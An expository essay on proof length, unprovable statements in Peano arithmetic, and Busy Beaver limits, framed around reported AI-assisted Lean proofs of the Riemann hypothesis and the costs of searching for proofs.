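AI results with a Lean certificate have a good but short record. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that nobody had yet had to retract one, while several AI results without a certificate had failed.

Lean's logic is stronger than ZF, so the code alone does not show that ZF proves the hypothesis, let alone that PA does. This hardly matters for whether the hypothesis is true, because it is a non-halting statement, and any such statement is true if a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves it.

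The proof also brings mathematicians little closer to BB(120). It removes one obstacle, the Riemann hypothesis, but determining BB(120) would still require settling Goldbach's conjecture, which a Turing machine with only 25 states can test. It would also require settling Paul Erdős's conjecture that every power of 2 above 256 has at least one 2 among its digits in base 3, which takes only 15 states.

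It is disputed how much of the work Claude did. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge guided it for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a similar contrast from Quanta Magazine between this long collaboration and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Marcus may be right that Claude needed the guidance to find the proof. The guidance made the search feasible within months, but it did not change what was provable from Lean's axioms.

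### Proof length

A theory's shortest proof of a statement may be too long for anyone to write down. Gödel noted in 1936 that adding axioms can enormously shorten proofs, as well as making new theorems provable. Let L be the sentence "PA has no proof of this sentence with fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols".

1. Suppose PA has such a proof. PA can then also prove that this proof exists, by going through it symbol by symbol. But L denies that it exists, so PA proves both L and its negation and is inconsistent.
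2. If PA is consistent, L is therefore true. Only finitely many strings are that short, so PA can prove L by examining all of them. Since L is true, every proof of it in PA has at least 10<sup>100</sup> symbols. The observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.
3. PA can carry out the reasoning in step 1. So PA + Con(PA) proves L in a proof of ordinary length.

L is provable in PA, but a model whose checker accepts only PA proofs could never submit a proof of it. Adding one more axiom to PA would make L easy to prove.

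No computable function limits how much an added axiom can shorten proofs. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski gave a short argument for this in 1971. Suppose a program could take the length of a proof in PA + Con(PA) and calculate an upper bound on the length of the shortest proof of the same statement in PA, if there is one. The program could then help decide which statements S follow from PA together with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent".

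1. Form the statement "PA is consistent, or S". It follows immediately from Con(PA), so it has a short proof in PA + Con(PA).
2. Calculate the limit on the length of its shortest proof in PA, and check every possible proof up to that length.
3. If one of them works, S follows from PA and the false axiom. If none does, it does not follow.

But PA with the false axiom is consistent, and no program can decide which statements are theorems of a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic. So the supposed program cannot exist.

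These theorems show that enormous gaps occur, but not that they occur for statements mathematicians care about. The gaps seen so far are much smaller. Alpöge originally said the Riemann proof was over 250,000 pages long, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this figure was a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that most of it is probably unnecessary, so the length is weak evidence of how long the shortest proof is.

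A common way to shorten a proof is to have the proof assistant run a program instead of writing out every logical step. The BB(5) proof takes under 40,000 lines of code because Rocq runs the deciders itself. Written out in full, the proof would have to trace the deciders' steps on more than 181 million machines.

### The cost of searching

Finding a proof usually takes far more work than checking it. *OpenAI Unleashed 10,000 AI Agents on a 90-Year-Old Maths Problem* (Puri, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or about a century of work by a single agent, to obtain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Each extra step in a proof multiplies the possibilities to search, so doubling the number of agents does not double the depth of the search.

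A better idea can help more than extra computing power. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, although the attempt produced a new result. The axioms did not change between that attempt and Alpöge's proof, so an observer who had taken the first failure as a sign of incompleteness would have been wrong.

An unsuccessful search for a proof looks the same whether the statement is independent or merely difficult, so an AI system's failure on an open problem is poor evidence that the problem lies beyond the limit. On the problems people have tried so far, a lack of time, computing power and ideas has always been enough to explain the failures.

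### Natural statements that PA cannot prove

Gödel's sentence and Con(T) come from logic itself. Logicians have long looked for independent statements that resemble ordinary mathematics, and found some for PA.

Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington published the first well-known one in 1977. It concerns colourings of sets of whole numbers. Choose a group size k, a number of colours c and a target m. The theorem states that if N is large enough, then however one colours the k-member subsets of the numbers from 1 to N with c colours, some set H has these properties:

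- H has at least m members.
- All k-member subsets of H have the same colour.
- H has at least as many members as its smallest number.

The set {3, 7, 20} meets the last condition, but {4, 7, 20} does not. Dropping that condition leaves a standard theorem of Frank Ramsey's, which PA can prove. The condition makes N grow so fast that PA can't prove a suitable N always exists.

In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that every sequence built by the following rule reaches 0. The starting number is written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the second number. That number is written in the same way using powers of 3, then replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the third, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, and the number of steps before it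 reaches 0 has more than 121 million digits. Laurence Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, although it can prove for each starting number separately that the sequence reaches 0.

Harvey Friedman found examples that need much stronger axioms. One is about trees (networks of points and links without loops). For every k there is an n such that, in any list of n trees where the ith has at most k + i points, one tree fits inside a later one. As k increases, the smallest such n grows vastly faster than the numbers in Goodstein's theorem, and even theories considerably stronger than PA cannot prove the statement.

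All three statements have the form "for every x there is a y", and the proofs that they are unprovable rely on how fast y grows. They are therefore limited evidence about Busy Beaver machines. The statement that Antihydra never halts is about one machine and involves no growing y. Most known independent non-halting statements express the consistency of some theory, directly or indirectly. Friedman has worked for decades on more natural ones, including the graph statement behind the 7,910-state machine, but he designed them to be independent.

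ZF proves the Paris-Harrington theorem, Goodstein's theorem and Friedman's theorem about trees. No famous number theory problem posed for its own sake has turned out to be independent of ZF. This record favours the optimists, but it is biased, because mathematicians can show that a statement is provable by proving it, while they have almost no methods for showing that an ordinary number-theoretic statement is independent. Some of the problems that are still open might be independent of ZF.

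### Whether BB(6) might be out of reach

The argument for independence starts from John Conway's 1972 proof that Collatz-like rules can imitate any program, so no program can settle every question about them. Some specific Collatz-like questions are therefore independent of ZF, assuming ZF is sound. In 2013 Conway argued that some quite simple Collatz-like statements may be true for no reason that a proof could express. The numbers would behave like coin tosses, and the event in question would never happen simply because it was too unlikely. Antihydra fits this description well. Aaronson also guesses that ZF's cut-off might be as low as 7, 8 or 9 states, which is close to Antihydra's six.

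The opposing argument is that Conway's result covers the class as a whole, and rules that imitate programs must be complex enough to encode them. Nobody has found a way to encode a proof search in a rule as simple as Antihydra's. Apparent randomness has also misled researchers. Skelet #1 looked chaotic for longer than any direct simulation could have followed, but it eventually repeats. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when it provably never does. Shawn Ligocki has suggested treating difficulty as a spectrum, with Fermat's Last Theorem, which was eventually proved, as an easier case of the same kind of problem.

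Past predictions slightly favour this second view, because Radó was too pessimistic about the four-state case and Brady about the five-state one. Blanchard and colleagues now predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6), but they describe this prediction as continuing "a long standing tradition of hope". The stronger reason for optimism is that every known independence proof uses an ingredient that Antihydra seems to lack. This is still only a lack of evidence for independence, and a precise probability for either outcome would be rash.

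A proof that PA cannot settle whether Antihydra halts would show that Antihydra runs forever, because PA can prove that any halting program halts. The researchers could then remove it from the list of holdouts.
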